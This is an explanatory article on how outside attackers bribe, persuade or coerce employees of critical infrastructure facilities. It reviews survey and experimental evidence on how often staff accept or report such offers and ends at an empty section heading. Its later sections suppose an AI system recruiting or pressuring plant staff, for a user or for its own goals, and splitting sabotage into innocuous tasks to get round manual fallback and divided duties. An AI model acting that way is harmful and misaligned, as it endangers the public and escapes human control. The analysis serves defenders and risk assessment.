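# Recruitment and bribery of critical infrastructure insiders by outside attackers

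## How outsiders get help from people inside a critical facility

Critical infrastructure means the facilities and networks that a society cannot do without for long, such as power stations and grids, waterworks, telephone and data networks, railways, ports, chemical plants, hospitals and banks. Outside attackers who want to steal from, spy on or sabotage these facilities sometimes target the staff instead of the computers. They pay, persuade or threaten an employee, who then opens a door, hands over a login or damages equipment. In *Risks to US Critical Infrastructure from Insider Threat* (2013), the US Department of Homeland Security counted sixteen critical sectors and warned that terrorists, organised crime groups and foreign states may collude with insiders or exploit them.

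An insider is a person whose job, contract or recent employment gives them access to an organisation's systems or knowledge of them. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), includes contractors, vendors, custodians, repair workers and people who used to have access. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues, 2018) collected nearly a dozen definitions, some of which cover only people who currently have legitimate access, while others also cover business partners and former staff. A definition that leaves out former staff would miss many attacks. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005), conducted for the Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University, examined 49 cases of computer sabotage in American critical infrastructure, and in 59 percent of them the saboteur no longer worked for the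 organisation.

### Office networks and control systems

A utility usually runs two quite different kinds of computer system. The office network carries email, payroll, billing and customer records. The control system consists of the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, covers programmable systems that interact with the physical environment and have their own performance, reliability and safety requirements. NIST includes control systems in this category, along with transport systems, building automation and the systems that control entry through doors.

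A waterworks has to keep running safely, so it cannot be shut down overnight for repairs the way an office server can. Availability usually comes before secrecy, and engineers often cannot patch old controllers at all. Operators therefore put much of their defence around the control system. They separate it from the office network and the internet, restrict remote connections and lock the control room. These barriers give a good deal of protection against remote attackers, but much less against someone who works inside them.

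Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, write that insiders, unlike outsiders, have the organisation's trust, legitimate access, an understanding of its security, and sometimes authority over colleagues. They judge that the insiders with the greatest potential for harm are those recruited and directed by a capable outside power, such as a hostile state. The outsider can add skill, money and a plan to the employee's access.

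The sabotage cases that Keeney and colleagues studied show roughly how far access can substitute for skill. In 61 percent of them, the insider used only fairly unsophisticated methods, such as ordinary user commands. In 92 percent of the cases where the insider took over or created an account for the sabotage, there was no sign of suspicious activity on it beforehand. Most of the organisations noticed only when a system behaved oddly or stopped. But none of the 49 victims was in energy, water, transport or chemicals (63 percent were in information and telecommunications), so the figures describe business computing and apply to pumps and breakers only by analogy.

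### Recruited, aggrieved, planted and deceived

A recruited insider acts for an outsider because of money, persuasion or threats. CISA calls this a "collusive" threat. An aggrieved insider acts on a private grievance, usually against the employer and usually without outside help. A planted insider took the job under false pretences, already intending harm. Martin and Mercer report that this is less common than becoming a threat after joining. A deceived insider unknowingly helps an attacker, for example by opening an attachment or holding a door for someone who looks as if they belong there.

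People do not always stay in one of these boxes. Someone with a grudge is also someone a recruiter would like to meet. Still, the distinction matters a good deal for reading the statistics, which look contradictory without it. Keeney and colleagues found that 85 percent of their saboteurs held a grievance before the incident and that revenge was at least part of the motive in 84 percent of cases. Yet when the Software Engineering Institute, in *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019), went through its own collection of roughly 1,100 malicious insiders, only 4.6 percent showed signs of being disgruntled. Outsiders had recruited or induced 14.0 percent, and 21.3 percent had worked with an outsider in some way. (The difference between those last two figures presumably includes insiders who went looking for a partner themselves.)

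Differences in how the studies selected cases explain most of the gap. Keeney and colleagues left out every case in which the insider mainly wanted money or information. The Software Engineering Institute drew mostly on federal criminal cases and included fraud and theft of intellectual property. Two thirds of the few disgruntled insiders in its sample had committed computer sabotage. So among Americans who were caught, sabotage was associated with grudges. According to CISA, outsiders often recruit insiders for fraud, theft of intellectual property or espionage. The best-known insider attack on a control system, at the Maroochy Shire sewage works in Australia, was also sabotage by someone with a grudge, a former contractor who acted alone.

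There is therefore very little data on employees who take bribes to sabotage control systems. This could be because such people are hard to find, or because few attackers have seriously looked. The 14.0 percent figure does not show which explanation is right, because it is a share of known offenders and leaves out everyone who turned down an offer.

### Motives, and whether they predict anything

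Intelligence officers commonly explain why people betray an employer by four motives, known as MICE: money, ideology, compromise and ego. Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (2013), published in a CIA journal, illustrates the motives with cases. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, did it for money, selling secrets to Moscow for an estimated $2.7 million. Ana Montes, an American defence analyst, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years out of ideology, without pay. Compromise means blackmail, and the standard example is an official whom a Soviet service lured into a sexual affair and then threatened with exposure. For ego, Payne and Mienie (2023) cite Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who thought highly of himself, disdained the bureau and passed its documents to Russian officials.

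Officers think of money first as a motive, and some evidence supports them. In a study of 104 Americans caught spying between 1947 and 1989, which Burkett cites, most gave money as their only or main reason. The proportion rose from 47 percent in the earlier decades to 74 percent in the 1980s. These reasons were self-reported, though, and Burkett thinks MICE explains behaviour only superficially. His proposed replacement draws on six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini. Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in 1985 intending to make a single sale for $50,000. Debt explains that visit but not obviously the nine years of spying that followed, for which Burkett gives much of the credit to a KGB officer who made no threats and worked to earn Ames's confidence. Burkett rates coercion lowest, because coerced agents tend to be resentful and do just enough to escape punishment.

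The labels are also hard to apply consistently. Burkett classifies Oleg Penkovsky, the Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States, under ideology. Payne and Mienie, who add a G for grievance to the acronym, classify him under grievance because he believed that his superiors had unfairly denied him a promotion. Careful writers still disagree about the motive of one of the most famous spies of the Cold War decades later, so a security manager is unlikely to do better with a current employee.

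Criminologists and auditors use a different scheme. In the 1940s Donald Cressey interviewed imprisoned embezzlers and found that they tended to have a problem they could tell no one about, a way to solve it by abusing a position of trust, and a rationale that let them still think of themselves as honest. Later writers turned this into the "fraud triangle" of pressure, opportunity and rationalisation. In 2004 David Wolfe and Dana Hermanson added capability, meaning the skill and nerve to commit the fraud, to form the "fraud diamond". For example, a plant technician might have gambling debts (pressure), work nights alone (opportunity), think the company is insured anyway (rationalisation) and know the equipment (capability).

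Cressey's embezzlers mostly had to supply these conditions themselves, whereas a recruiter can provide the money or the threat, an excuse, and perhaps the technical means. The opportunity still comes from the insider's job, and the employer has more control over it than over any other element of the diamond.

Neither the fraud triangle nor the fraud diamond has been much use for predicting which insiders will agree to help. Moore and Pope (2026), in *The Political Dimension in White Collar Crime and Financial Crises*, cite a review in which 27 of 33 studies supported all three sides of the triangle, but they judge the triangle's value for predicting and controlling behaviour to be "still very much in question". Matei and Bulău, in *Rationalization* (2024), note that little empirical work has tested how the diamond's four elements relate to one another.

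Nearly all of this research starts with known offenders. An embezzler's past will contain a debt or a resentment somewhere, but to predict anything, researchers would also need to know how many people had the same debts and resentments and kept doing their jobs. *Assessing the Mind of the Malicious Insider* makes this point about narcissistic and antisocial traits, which turn up most often in studies of spies but "relatively rarely" lead anyone to a malicious act. If, for illustration, one employee in 10,000 would ever sell access and some trait tripled the odds, 9,997 of every 10,000 people with the trait would still never sell it.

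Ruohonen and Saddiqa (2024), in *What Do We Know About the Psychology of Insider Threats?*, reviewed 82 papers and found the field "fairly immature", with no easily available public data on the insiders whom organisations catch. Martin and Mercer likewise say that practitioners are still struggling to find valid predictors. Outside recruiters will therefore not learn from this literature whom to approach, and have to find out by asking.

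### What happens when an outsider asks

A solicitation is an outsider's request for an employee's help against the employer. The basic sequence is contact, offer, answer, act and payment, though some recruiters pay part of the money early and many approaches never get past the first message. The answer is the dangerous moment for the recruiter, because the offer has already revealed that there is a plot.

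An employee can accept the approach, ignore it, refuse quietly, or report it to the employer or the police, as a Tesla employee in Nevada did in 2020. The acceptance rate is the share of people approached who agree to help, and the reporting rate is the share who report the approach. The two may add up to well under 100 percent because some people delete the message or say no without telling anyone. They have done nothing wrong, but their employer doesn't find out about the approach, and the recruiter can try a colleague.

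This silent group can be large. In 2020 psychologists at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, had a fictitious recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary write to 300 randomly chosen employees of one company on LinkedIn. Each employee got three messages, and each message was more blatant than the last. According to MITRE's *Economic Espionage*, no more than 39 percent reported them. (A later paper from the same team gives the figure as 35 percent.)

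*Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations* (Caputo, Danley and Ratcliff, 2024) tested whether practice would raise the reporting rate. Seventy-two MITRE employees who volunteered for training read the usual security slides, and half of them then practised on test messages for about five weeks, with feedback. Over the following year, the researchers sent both groups messages that tried to elicit sensitive information. The slides-only group reported 31.0 percent of them and the practised group 54.7 percent. One test came as a text message, which nobody in the slides-only group reported. Practice also raised false alarms about harmless networking messages from 8.5 to 18.2 percent, which seems an acceptable trade-off.

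Only 3.9 percent of one group and 1.3 percent of the other replied to the messages. These are not acceptance rates, because the messages asked for information without offering a bribe, replying is far short of agreeing to help, and the participants were defence-sector staff who had signed up for a security study. The more transferable result is that even people who work in national security and have just been trained often tell no one about a suspicious approach.

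### Why the question arises for AI

When a facility's computers fail or its control system cannot be trusted, its last defence may be manual fallback, in which on-site staff run the facility by hand. They read the gauges, turn the valves and throw the breakers themselves. An attacker who has taken over every screen in the building, whether a person or an AI, still cannot operate the equipment by hand.

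Martin and Mercer observe that most AI systems can currently affect the physical world only through something else, such as an infrastructure control system, although robots and drones are reducing that dependence. If staff bypass the control system and run the facility manually, the obvious remaining route is through other people. An AI recruiter could use that route by finding, contacting and paying or pressuring people, either for a human user or for goals of its own. Manual fallback depends on staff being on the facility's side, so an adversary who can win some of them over may be able to undo it.

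Whether bribery would work in practice depends partly on how many people the attacker would need. A bribed operator's colleagues can notice what the operator is doing, reverse it and raise the alarm. Where running the facility by hand takes a whole shift of workers, a recruiter might have to win over several people, any of whom could go to the police instead.

Security institutions have begun to address parts of this problem. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), from the American think tank SCSP, covers the use of AI throughout the process by which spies recruit agents, including persuasive dialogue, scale and autonomous decision-making. CISA added material on AI to its insider threat guide in September 2026, but SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) describes that material as limited to AI that manipulates or deceives employees. That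 description fits deceived insiders better than bribed ones. An employee who is openly offered money and understands what it is for has not been tricked, so training people to spot fakes will do little against bribery. The outcome depends on whether the employee accepts and, if not, whether they tell anyone about the offer.

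## Three views on how easily an AI could find willing staff

There are three views on how easily an AI could recruit someone inside a waterworks or power station to give it access or damage equipment. On the volume view, it would succeed by asking enough people, because many would accept a large enough bribe and it needs only one. On the refusal view, it would usually fail, because most staff would refuse or report the offer, and vetting has already removed many of those who would accept. On the barrier view, it might well find someone, but one recruit could do little in a facility that divides duties and protects its equipment independently. Each view draws on several writers, most of whom were writing about ransomware gangs, nuclear theft or chemical accidents rather than AI.

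### The volume view

A human recruiter can approach only so many people, since each approach takes time and risks exposure. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) write that security planners have long relied on this limit. Planners assume that attackers must find accomplices through slow channels such as dark-web forums, encrypted messaging or personal contacts, which limits the scale of any attack that needs people on the ground. Mehta and Deshkumar studied RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for paid tasks, and argue that recruitment is becoming much easier because software can post the jobs, escrow reduces the need for trust, and workers see the task but not its purpose. Defenders therefore have to consider what AI agents can pay a human to do.

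The arithmetic is the strongest part of this view. If only one employee in 1,000 would accept, and each decides independently, 3,000 approaches give about a 95 percent chance of at least one acceptance. A human recruiter would need years to hold 3,000 careful conversations, whereas an AI system could hold many at once. The argument is strongest for an attacker who would settle for any facility. At a single plant with 300 staff, the same acceptance rate gives only about a one in four chance, even if the recruiter approaches everyone and nobody raises the alarm.

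Some employees will take bribes. TrendAI's *What Cybercriminals Look For in Corporate Insiders* describes an organised market for such insiders, with brokers and referral bonuses. An AI recruiter might not need people who are willing to commit a crime, because someone who sees nothing wrong with a task has no reason to refuse it. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that an AI agent could combine persuasion with payment, and could split a crime into tasks so innocuous that the people doing them never learn what they are part of.

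None of these authors shows that plant operators would commit sabotage for money. Krook leaves attacks on critical infrastructure to future research. The workers on RentAHuman are members of the public without access to a control room, and requesters had filled very few of the places they advertised. Mehta and Deshkumar also caution that a person may still be behind a job posted through software. Hiding the purpose of a task would also be harder inside a plant. A courier can deliver a parcel without wondering why, but an operator will probably be suspicious if a stranger offers them money to leave a door unlocked.

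### The refusal view

SC Media's *Are cybercriminals actively recruiting your employees to attack you with ransomware?* reports security experts' views on a survey in which nearly half of the executives said that attackers had approached them or their colleagues. Jon DiMaggio thought the figure was probably wrong, and asked why, if it were right, there were not many more arrests and indictments. Allan Liska, of the security company Recorded Future, knew that ransomware gangs were trying to recruit employees but had not seen a big rise in attacks that insiders started. He said that employees don't trust the gangs and that the penalty for getting caught far outweighs whatever the gangs offer. He knew of one case in which the employee got caught and the gang never paid.

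DiMaggio's and Liska's points support the refusal view to different degrees. If gangs make many approaches and few attacks follow, most employees must be turning them down. But if DiMaggio is right that approaches are much rarer than the survey suggests, the lack of arrests is weak evidence of what employees would do when offers become common. Successful insiders may also avoid being caught. Martin and Mercer write that organisations systematically underestimate covert insider activity because they "mistake the absence of evidence for evidence of absence".

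Liska's explanation also applies to AI recruiters. An escrow service might reassure an employee that they would be paid, but it would not reduce the prison sentence they risk.

Vetting is meant to reduce the number of people who would take the risk. *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guide for nuclear operators, recommends that employers check applicants' identity, work history and trustworthiness, and look for debts, grievances, addictions or other sources of leverage. Employers should repeat the assessment during employment, more often and more thoroughly for people with the most access. The guide also suggests helping staff in financial or personal difficulty, which could remove a recruiter's leverage, and encouraging staff to report intimidation.

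According to the same guide, some insiders would use force and others rely on stealth, and the stealthy ones can be expected to give up if they are likely to be identified. Every colleague who reports an approach makes identification more likely, so a recruiter who writes to hundreds of employees at one site makes the job more dangerous for the one who might have said yes. Since the strictest checks apply to the most sensitive positions, recruits should be scarcest where they could do the most harm. The IAEA does not claim that vetting makes recruits rare, and much of its guide is about stopping insiders who have passed every check.

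### The barrier view

The IAEA advises operators to divide areas, duties, working hours and information so that one insider is unlikely to have enough access, authority or knowledge to complete a malicious act. For some work it recommends a two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to be present or to agree. They must be able to see each other and the material, and both need enough training to recognise a wrong procedure.

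Requiring two people to act together makes recruitment much harder. If one employee in 1,000 would accept an offer, the chance that two particular colleagues both would is one in a million, provided that their decisions are independent. They may not be, since friends can persuade each other to accept. The IAEA warns that long association makes pairs complacent and recommends rotating them.

Someone can hold the barrier view and still have little faith in vetting. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of controls for protecting advanced AI models, calls dual authorisation particularly important because private-sector vetting has limits against sophisticated adversaries.

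Plant engineers build a second kind of barrier into the equipment. A pressure relief valve, for example, opens without a computer when the pressure gets too high, so a hacker cannot switch it off remotely. Marszal's *Managing the Cybersecurity Threat to Hazardous Process Plants* describes a way to check whether a plant has enough such devices. Reviewers ask whether an attacker in control of the computers could start each accident scenario that the plant's engineers have already identified. If so, they ask whether the attacker could also disable every safeguard against it. A scenario passes if at least one safeguard is beyond the attacker's reach.

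Marszal, who runs the engineering firm Kenexis, thinks safeguards of this kind can protect a plant against almost any conceivable cyberattack, but only if engineers install them wherever they are needed. In his example, a chemical reactor loses its cooling hydrogen and overheats uncontrollably. No self-contained mechanical device can prevent this, so the engineers have to add a separate analog shutdown circuit. De Salis, in *CYBER and IEC61511*, also argues that plants need genuinely independent barriers as well as network protection. But O'Brien (2023), in *Securing Automated Safeguards from Cyberattacks*, warns that one attack can compromise several safeguards that risk assessors had treated as independent.

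These engineers are mainly concerned with remote attackers, and an employee standing next to the equipment is a different problem. Marszal's slides, *Security PHA review for analyzing process plant vulnerability to cyberattack*, describe a person opening a valve by hand as not hackable "yet". Bribery is one way this could change, so the barrier view has to include divided duties as well as mechanical devices.

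### Six questions that divide them

1. How often do people accept? An acceptance rate of one in a few hundred would favour the volume view, unless so many others reported the approach that the recruiter was stopped first. A rate near zero would favour the refusal view. The barrier view can tolerate quite a high rate, up to the point where a recruiter could win over several people on the same shift.

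2. Does bribery in telecom and finance carry over to plants? TrendAI lists telecom insiders among the most sought-after and describes industry and energy as seemingly the least targeted sector. If criminals neglect plants only because there is less money in them, that favours the volume view, since a saboteur isn't looking for a profit. If plant workers are less willing to endanger people than a phone company's staff are to move a number, the refusal view gains. And if criminals stay away because a single plant worker can't deliver much, the barrier view does.

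3. Do threats work where money fails? Armaan Mahbod of the security company DTEX, whom SC Media also interviewed, expects blackmail of employees to become more common. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, point out that no background check can stop people from acting to protect their families, and that coercing two keyholders can defeat a rule that requires both. If an AI could make such threats effectively from a distance, this would strengthen the volume view and weaken the other two. If most victims go to the police, or if a credible threat requires a gang on the doorstep, the refusal view holds up better.

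4. How much can one person damage? *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2021) rates the potential impact of an insider as high, because insiders already have access and know the grid well enough to choose their target carefully. The IAEA adds that someone with privileged computer access might compromise physically separate equipment remotely and all at once. If one person can cause severe and lasting harm, one yes really is enough, as the volume view holds. If colleagues and independent devices usually contain the damage, the barrier view is right, and Bunn and Sagan do think that genuine defence in depth can be very hard for an insider to beat.

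5. Does vetting stop recruits? The refusal view needs checks that remove most of the people who would accept, and continuing observation that catches those who change later. Bunn and Sagan doubt that employers can count on either. Background checks often miss warning signs, they write, and even close monitoring can fail: Aldrich Ames passed lie detector tests. If vetting mostly screens out people with an obvious problem on their record, the volume view gains, and facilities have to depend more on barriers.

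6. Can an AI recruit as well as people do? Burkett credited much of Ames's long service to a KGB officer who patiently earned his confidence. An AI that could do this with thousands of employees at once would greatly strengthen the volume view. If employees won't risk prison for a faceless stranger, or if AI developers' safeguards block the attempt, the refusal view gains. The barrier view depends on whether an AI could coordinate several recruits. Operators divide duties so that no one person can complete a harmful act, and the task-splitting that Krook describes could put the pieces back together without any of the recruits seeing the whole.

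## Surveys of how often employees are approached and whether they would accept

The volume view and the refusal view disagree mainly about the acceptance rate, which the following survey figures don't measure. In one poll, 65 percent of executives said that attackers had approached them or their staff. In another, 13 percent of British employees said they had sold a login or knew someone who had. Among students heading for technology jobs, 58 percent said they would leak a patient's records for money. The first two figures don't count individual employees, because they combine respondents' own experiences with other people's. The students' answers about how much money they would want are more informative than the headline figures, and a few experiments have tested what people do when offered a real bribe.

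### How many companies have had an approach

In autumn 2021 the polling firm Pulse asked 100 North American IT and security executives whether attackers had directly approached them or their employees for help planning ransomware attacks, which use malicious software to lock or steal data so that the attacker can demand payment. Hitachi ID, which sells software for managing logins and access, commissioned the poll. Forty-eight percent of the executives said yes, 43 percent said no and 9 percent were unsure. Pulse polled 100 executives again between 7 December 2021 and 4 January 2022, and the share who said yes rose to 65 percent, according to Hitachi ID's *The Rising Insider Threat* (2022).

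News coverage soon presented both figures as shares of people rather than companies. MarTech Series' *Hackers Have Approached Employees from Nearly 50% of Businesses* correctly refers to businesses in its title, but the text gives 48 percent as a share of "employees and leaders". SC Media's *Insider threat recruitment on the rise* likewise reports that 65 percent of "executives and employees" had been approached. But each executive was answering for a whole company, which in the second poll always had more than 5,000 staff, and could answer yes if a single employee had received one email.

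The share of companies with an approached employee can be far higher than the share of employees who have been approached. If companies each had 10,000 employees, and each employee had a one in 10,000 chance of ever having been approached, about 63 percent of the companies would have at least one approached employee, which is close to Pulse's figure. The true rate per employee could be much higher, because executives don't hear about every approach, but the poll gives no way to tell.

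The rise from 48 to 65 percent is also hard to believe. Neither question set a time limit, so a company that said yes in the autumn should still have said yes in December. Taken literally, the two polls imply that a third of the companies without a known approach got their first one within a few weeks. Chance could account for much of this, since with 100 people in each poll the true rise could be as small as about 4 points. Pulse also dropped the word "directly" from the second version of the question and asked about "aiding" attacks instead of "planning" them, so an executive who had seen a mass-mailed offer could more easily say yes. Email was the most common channel in the second poll, at 59 percent. The mix of companies changed too. Byrd (2021), in *Survey*, reports that 73 percent of the first group worked for organisations with more than 10,000 staff. Fewer of the second group worked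 for organisations that large, which should if anything have lowered the figure.

Hitachi ID's own spokesperson told SC Media that the original 48 percent had "caught our attention given how high it was". Jon DiMaggio suspected that the executives were reporting a perception rather than counted incidents. Allan Liska said he would need a second survey before he was convinced. Hitachi ID released one within weeks, but it used a looser question, so it was probably not the kind of survey Liska meant.

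Of the executives who reported an approach, 49 percent said their company had suffered a ransomware attack. The totals imply that only about 17 percent of the others had. Pulse didn't ask whether the approach or the attack came first, although Sims writes in *Most North American executives and employees have been asked to assist* that the approached companies "later" became victims, which would suggest that the recruiters were succeeding. Some gangs advertise for insiders in the ransom note itself, so some of the reported approaches may have come with the attack.

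### What attackers offered, and who reported it

Among the 65 executives who knew of an approach, 57 percent said the attackers had offered cash or bitcoin worth less than $500,000. Some reported offers of more than $1 million. Pulse did not ask whether anyone had accepted, so the poll does not measure the acceptance rate.

When the survey asked about reporting, 49 percent of respondents said that they or their employees had told federal law enforcement, 31 percent had told the company, 18 percent had told both and 2 percent had told nobody. The reporting rate was therefore 98 percent, compared with at most 39 percent in MITRE's LinkedIn test.

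The MITRE figure is a much better guide. MITRE knew whom it had written to, so it could count the people who kept quiet. Executives usually learn about an approach because someone reported it, so the Pulse poll almost necessarily misses employees who deleted the message or took the money. Its results are also odd, because nearly half the executives said the report had gone to federal law enforcement but not to the company, even though they were company executives and knew about it. If the answers are right, about 44 of the 100 companies had gone to federal law enforcement, which makes the lack of indictments that puzzled DiMaggio even harder to explain.

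### British employees who sell logins, or know someone who has

In a survey by Cifas, a not-for-profit fraud prevention service in Britain, 13 percent of employees said that in the past 12 months they had sold their login details to a former colleague or knew someone who had. The headline Cifas gave the results, *One in eight workers (13%) admit to selling company logins* (2026), wrongly describes all of them as sellers. Cifas hasn't published a separate figure for the sellers.

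The second half of that question could easily account for nearly all the yes answers. Suppose each respondent would know about a sale by any of 50 people, including themselves. If one person in 360 had sold a login, about 13 percent of respondents would then say yes. The one in 360 is only illustrative, because nobody knows how many colleagues' sales a typical employee would know about, and some of what employees report will be gossip. But it shows that "one in eight" could be more than 40 times too high.

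In July 2025, the polling company Opinion Matters surveyed 2,000 British employees of firms with at least 1,000 staff, according to Cifas' *A fifth of UK employees admit to ‘moonlighting’ for a competitor* (2025). Help Net Security's *Your coworker might be selling company logins, and thinks it’s fine* reports that respondents read five fictional scenarios and said whether each was justifiable and whether they or someone they knew had done something similar. The sample is much larger than Pulse's, and the question about justification at least concerns the respondent's own view. Thirteen percent called selling a login justifiable, and 75 percent called it completely unjustified.

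The 13 percent figure is limited evidence of how many employees an outside attacker could recruit, because the buyer in the question was a former colleague, whom an employee might like and trust. Someone who sees little harm in selling a password to a former colleague hasn't agreed to sell one to a criminal, let alone to help damage a pump.

Approval rose steeply with seniority. Thirty-two percent of senior managers called the sale justifiable, as did 36 percent of directors, 43 percent of top executives and 81 percent of business owners. Senior people tend to have the widest access, so this would be very bad news if it were true. But the 81 percent should carry no weight, and the figure for top executives probably deserves little more. Few people own a firm with over 1,000 staff, so a sample of 2,000 employees would normally contain only a handful, and Cifas doesn't say how many there were.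 Some of the "owners" may have ticked the wrong box, exaggerated their position or clicked through the questionnaire without reading it, and a few dozen careless answers would dominate such a small group. A genuine owner may also have understood the question differently, because letting a former colleague into your own company's systems isn't a betrayal of your employer.

A higher figure of 18 percent comes from Cifas' *What Happens When Fraud Tempts UK Workers?*, which reports that "An eighth (18%)" of professionals admitted selling login details. The 18 is almost certainly a misprint, because an eighth is 12.5 percent and both of Cifas' press releases give 13. Hale, in *'These findings aren't isolated incidents'*, repeated it as "one in five" workers having sold credentials. That claim also omits the words "or know someone who has", so the share of employees who have sold credentials themselves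 might be a fraction of a percent.

### What students say it would take

Researchers at the University at Buffalo have twice asked students how much money would persuade them to break HIPAA, the American law that protects the privacy of health records. In *Good News and Bad News About Incentives*, Gaia, Wang and colleagues (2020) analysed answers from 523 students on an undergraduate information technology course, who earned extra exam points for taking part. In one scenario, the student is a nurse's aide earning $30,000 a year, and a friend wants information about a patient. Students were asked, "What amount of money would you receive to make this acceptable?" The wording implies that some amount would, although students could also answer that none would. Forty-six percent named an amount, compared with 35 percent when the student was a doctor earning $200,000.

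The 58 percent reported in the news in January 2026 comes from the second study, which Manne (2026) announced for the university in *Study finds many industry insiders would illegally sell personal health data*. The participants were again undergraduates, not industry insiders. The data appear to be the same as in a 2024 conference paper by Amo, Sanders and colleagues, *Economic Incentives and Perceptions as Critical Factors for Understanding Insider Hacking Behavior*, which also has 523 participants, 306 of whom named a price. The conference abstract gives 42 percent instead of 58, but 42 percent is roughly the share who refused. This time the students imagined being a hospital computer technician with a large student loan, a rent increase and maxed-out credit cards, whose friend at a media company wanted information about a very famous patient.

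The prices tell us more than the totals do:

| Lowest price named | Nurse's aide, Gaia and colleagues | Indebted technician, Amo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 8% | 10% |
| $10,000 to $99,999 | 10% | 8% |
| $100,000 to $999,999 | 12% | about 20% |
| $1 million or more | 16% | about 20% |
| No amount | 54% | 41% |

In both studies about 18 percent of the students would do it for less than $100,000. The whole of the increase from 46 to 58 percent comes from people who wanted more than that. Someone who asks for over $1 million to look up a friend's patient may simply be refusing in a playful way, and Gaia and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone would offer an insider more than $100,000 for medical records. (A government that wanted to black out a city might have a bigger budget than a gossip magazine.)

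Need affected the answers much more than salary did. Gaia and colleagues also asked students to imagine that their mother would die without a $100,000 treatment, and that a media outlet would pay that amount for a politician's medical records. Seventy-eight percent said they would take the money. Sixty-five percent said they would take $50,000 to save a best friend. Only 14 percent refused in all five scenarios. Expecting to get caught deterred some students, but not most. In the mother scenario, 91 percent of those who put the risk of being caught at a quarter or less said yes, as did 65 percent of those who thought detection was almost certain.

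These scenarios fit the IAEA's advice that employers should help staff in financial or personal trouble. They are weak evidence about bribery in general, because recruiters can't usually create a need like a mother's operation, and many people would think it right to break a privacy rule to save her life. As a warning, half the students first read about real people who had been fined or jailed for breaking the law, but this made no significant difference to how likely they thought they were to get caught.

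Before the 2020 study, the same group ran a pilot with 64 medical residents and 32 executive MBA students. Only six of the 96 named a price, and those prices ran from $50,000 to $1 billion. Gaia and colleagues think the high-status professionals were hiding their real willingness to look good, so they switched to undergraduates. They may be partly right, but the professionals may also have been telling the truth, since a doctor in training has a career to lose, unlike a 21-year-old imagining a hospital job. Control room operators with families, pensions and years of service are more like the residents in this respect. The pilot can't settle much, because six in 96 is consistent with a true rate of about 3 to 13 percent and the researchers rewrote the questionnaire before the main study.

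Surveys of working staff don't always produce such low figures. Pecci (2018), in *Survey*, describes an Accenture survey in which 18 percent of health employees said they would be willing to sell confidential data to unauthorised parties, some for as little as $500 to $1,000. Hypothetical questions about much the same offence have produced figures of 6, 18, 46 and 58 percent, and the differences in wording and participants are large enough to obscure any underlying rate.

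### When the offer is real

A person who says in a survey that they would accept a bribe risks nothing, earns nothing and harms nobody. This could bias the answers in either direction. Some respondents may claim they would take a bribe but refuse a real offer, while others may hide that they would accept one.

*Can Corruption Be Studied in the Lab?* (Armantier and Boly, 2008) is one of the few direct comparisons of bribe-taking in the laboratory and in the field. People in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, took what they thought was an ordinary job grading 20 exam papers. The eleventh paper came with money and a request to find few mistakes in it. Another group did the same task in a Montreal laboratory, knowing that it was an experiment. Higher wages made graders less likely to take the bribe in both places, but a larger bribe made acceptance more likely only in Ouagadougou, where people believed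 the situation was real. This casts some doubt on the Buffalo studies, which were trying to measure the effect of money. However, the two groups also came from different countries, which may explain part of the difference. *A controlled field experiment on corruption* (Armantier and Boly, 2011) confirmed that graders responded to bigger bribes and found that monitoring and punishment can deter them.

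Police forces have a longer record of such experiments, which they call integrity tests. Undercover testers give an officer an opportunity to steal or take a bribe and watch what the officer does. *The efficacy of undercover integrity testing in preventing corruption*, from U4, a Norwegian anti-corruption centre, collects the results. In New York in the 1990s, 355 random tests involving 762 officers found no criminal failures and seven breaches of procedure. Of 45 tests on officers the department already suspected, 12 ended in a criminal failure. Romania's interior ministry used both random and targeted tests; 28 percent of the 136 employees tested between 2007 and 2010 failed, as did 16 percent of the 239 tested between 2011 and 2013. Hungary carried out 8,830 tests over ten years, and 137 of them (about 1.6 percent) led to criminal or administrative proceedings.

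The New York result is the best evidence in this group for the refusal view, because the testers picked officers who were not under suspicion and the temptation was real. It does not rule out the volume view. Even if each officer is treated as an independent trial, zero failures in 762 is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 250, and a recruiter who can contact thousands of people could succeed with a much lower rate. The random tests were also fairly crude, so some officers may have recognised them. On the other side, the Romanian and Hungarian figures come from places where small bribes to officials were a familiar problem, and pocketing a banknote as a traffic officer is far less frightening than sabotaging a substation.

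Testing also seems to change how people treat real offers. In Moldova, public officials reported 18 bribe offers and other attempts at improper influence in the seven and a half months before a testing law took effect in 2014, or about 2 a month. In the four and a half months afterwards they reported 158, or about 35 a month. Officials also received training in how to respond to offers, so the tests may not explain the whole increase, but an official who thinks any briber might be a tester has a strong reason to report every offer. An employer could similarly lead employees to suspect that an AI recruiter might be a test.

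### Operators of power, water and transport

No published survey seems to have asked plant operators, grid controllers or railway signallers whether anyone has offered them a bribe, or whether they would take one. Amo and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which more than three quarters of critical infrastructure organisations had seen a rise in insider-driven cyber threats over three years. But those threats include negligence and honest mistakes as well as crime, and the figure, like Pulse's, counts organisations, not employees.

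An anonymous questionnaire would be an inexpensive start if it asked employees about their own experience, set a time limit and distinguished a mass email from a personal offer. It could measure fairly well how often employees are approached and how often they don't report it. To measure acceptance, a utility would have to send realistic offers to its own staff, as MITRE did, though without offering money. This is harder to justify. U4 notes that such tests can amount to entrapment if the testers push too hard, and the Australian Federal Police found that random tests could damage morale and productivity. A power company that relies on its operators' loyalty in an emergency might reasonably decide not to run them.

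## The 2020 attempt to bribe a Tesla employee in Nevada

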